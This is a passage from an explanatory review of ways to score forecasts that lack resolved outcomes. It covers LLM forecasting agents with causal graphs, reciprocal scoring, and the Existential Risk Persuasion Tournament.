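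Averaged over six models, searching raised accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Drawing a graph as well lowered it to 64.4%, so setting out the causes explicitly didn't help the agents choose an answer. Correct forecasts did rest on somewhat better evidence:

| | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search only: relevant sources | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph: relevant sources | 62.6% | 48.0% |
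| Search and graph: key events found | 10.8% | 8.0% |

This is weak evidence that good reasoning leads to correct forecasts, because the references explain what happened. An agent that expected the actual outcome would cite more of the same articles and events than one that expected the opposite, even if both reasoned equally well. Many key events may also have occurred after the simulated date, which would help explain why the agents found so few.

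The references contain mistakes too. Human annotators checked 492 of the events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, most often because the cited article didn't support the event. Chi and colleagues present the graphs as approximate and use them only for evaluation. A developer who used them as a reward would pass these errors on to the model and still have to wait for the outcome.

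### Predicting what skilled forecasters will say

Some questions, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, resolve too late for forecasts to be scored against the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed using other people's forecasts instead. Their method divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If the others are competent and honest, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right answer. Rewarding a model for matching a market price relies on the same idea.

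The method can fail if people expect little effort from each other. In the researchers' example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once they agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer. But if they know that at least one of them always models carefully, and expect careful modeling to lead to the same number, the only stable choice is for all of them to do it.

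Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other group won't have. To address this, the researchers propose using large groups that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$. Friends in opposite groups could still agree on their answers in advance, so organizers need to keep members anonymous.

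The researchers tested the incentive on 1,284 people, who predicted ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. A third group knew that nobody would score its forecasts. The table shows each group's median error in standardized units, where lower is better.

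| Scored against | Central estimate | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Matching the panel worked as well as trying to predict the outcome when scored on central estimates, but was slightly but significantly worse when scored on the full range (p = 0.03). The full-range score deserves little weight because it adds up the squared distances between the result and all five of a person's percentile estimates, so it favors a narrow range even when a wide one reflects the person's actual uncertainty.

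*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this experiment didn't fully test reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted the forecasts of a fixed expert panel, whose own prizes depended on real outcomes. In true reciprocal scoring, two groups predict each other's forecasts and neither is rewarded for matching a real outcome, so there is a risk that everyone settles on a low-effort answer. Karger and colleagues did run that version with two teams of a dozen forecasters, who estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' estimates converged, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments didn't adopt.

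In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose using the method for more than probabilities. For example, forecasters could predict how insightful others will find an explanation. Judgments of quality could then be scored, but the score would measure agreement between judges, not whether the explanation is sound.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest trial of these ideas was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts (reciprocal scoring).

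The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Those estimates may not be more reliable, because predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is still testing the link between the two.

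Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that these scores identify skilled forecasters almost as well as scoring forecasts against results does. That evidence has to come from questions that have resolved, and it may not apply to forecasts for 2100.

Because the two groups disagree, the organizers' choice of reference group also partly decides who looks accurate. An estimate of 6% would score perfectly against the experts' median and worse against the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172 in the tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

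Both groups also greatly underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. If one participant had said 30% and another 2%, scoring them by squared distance from the superforecasters' figure would have given the first a penalty of 0.077 and the second almost none. Scoring them against the actual outcome would have given the first a penalty of 0.49 and the second 0.96.
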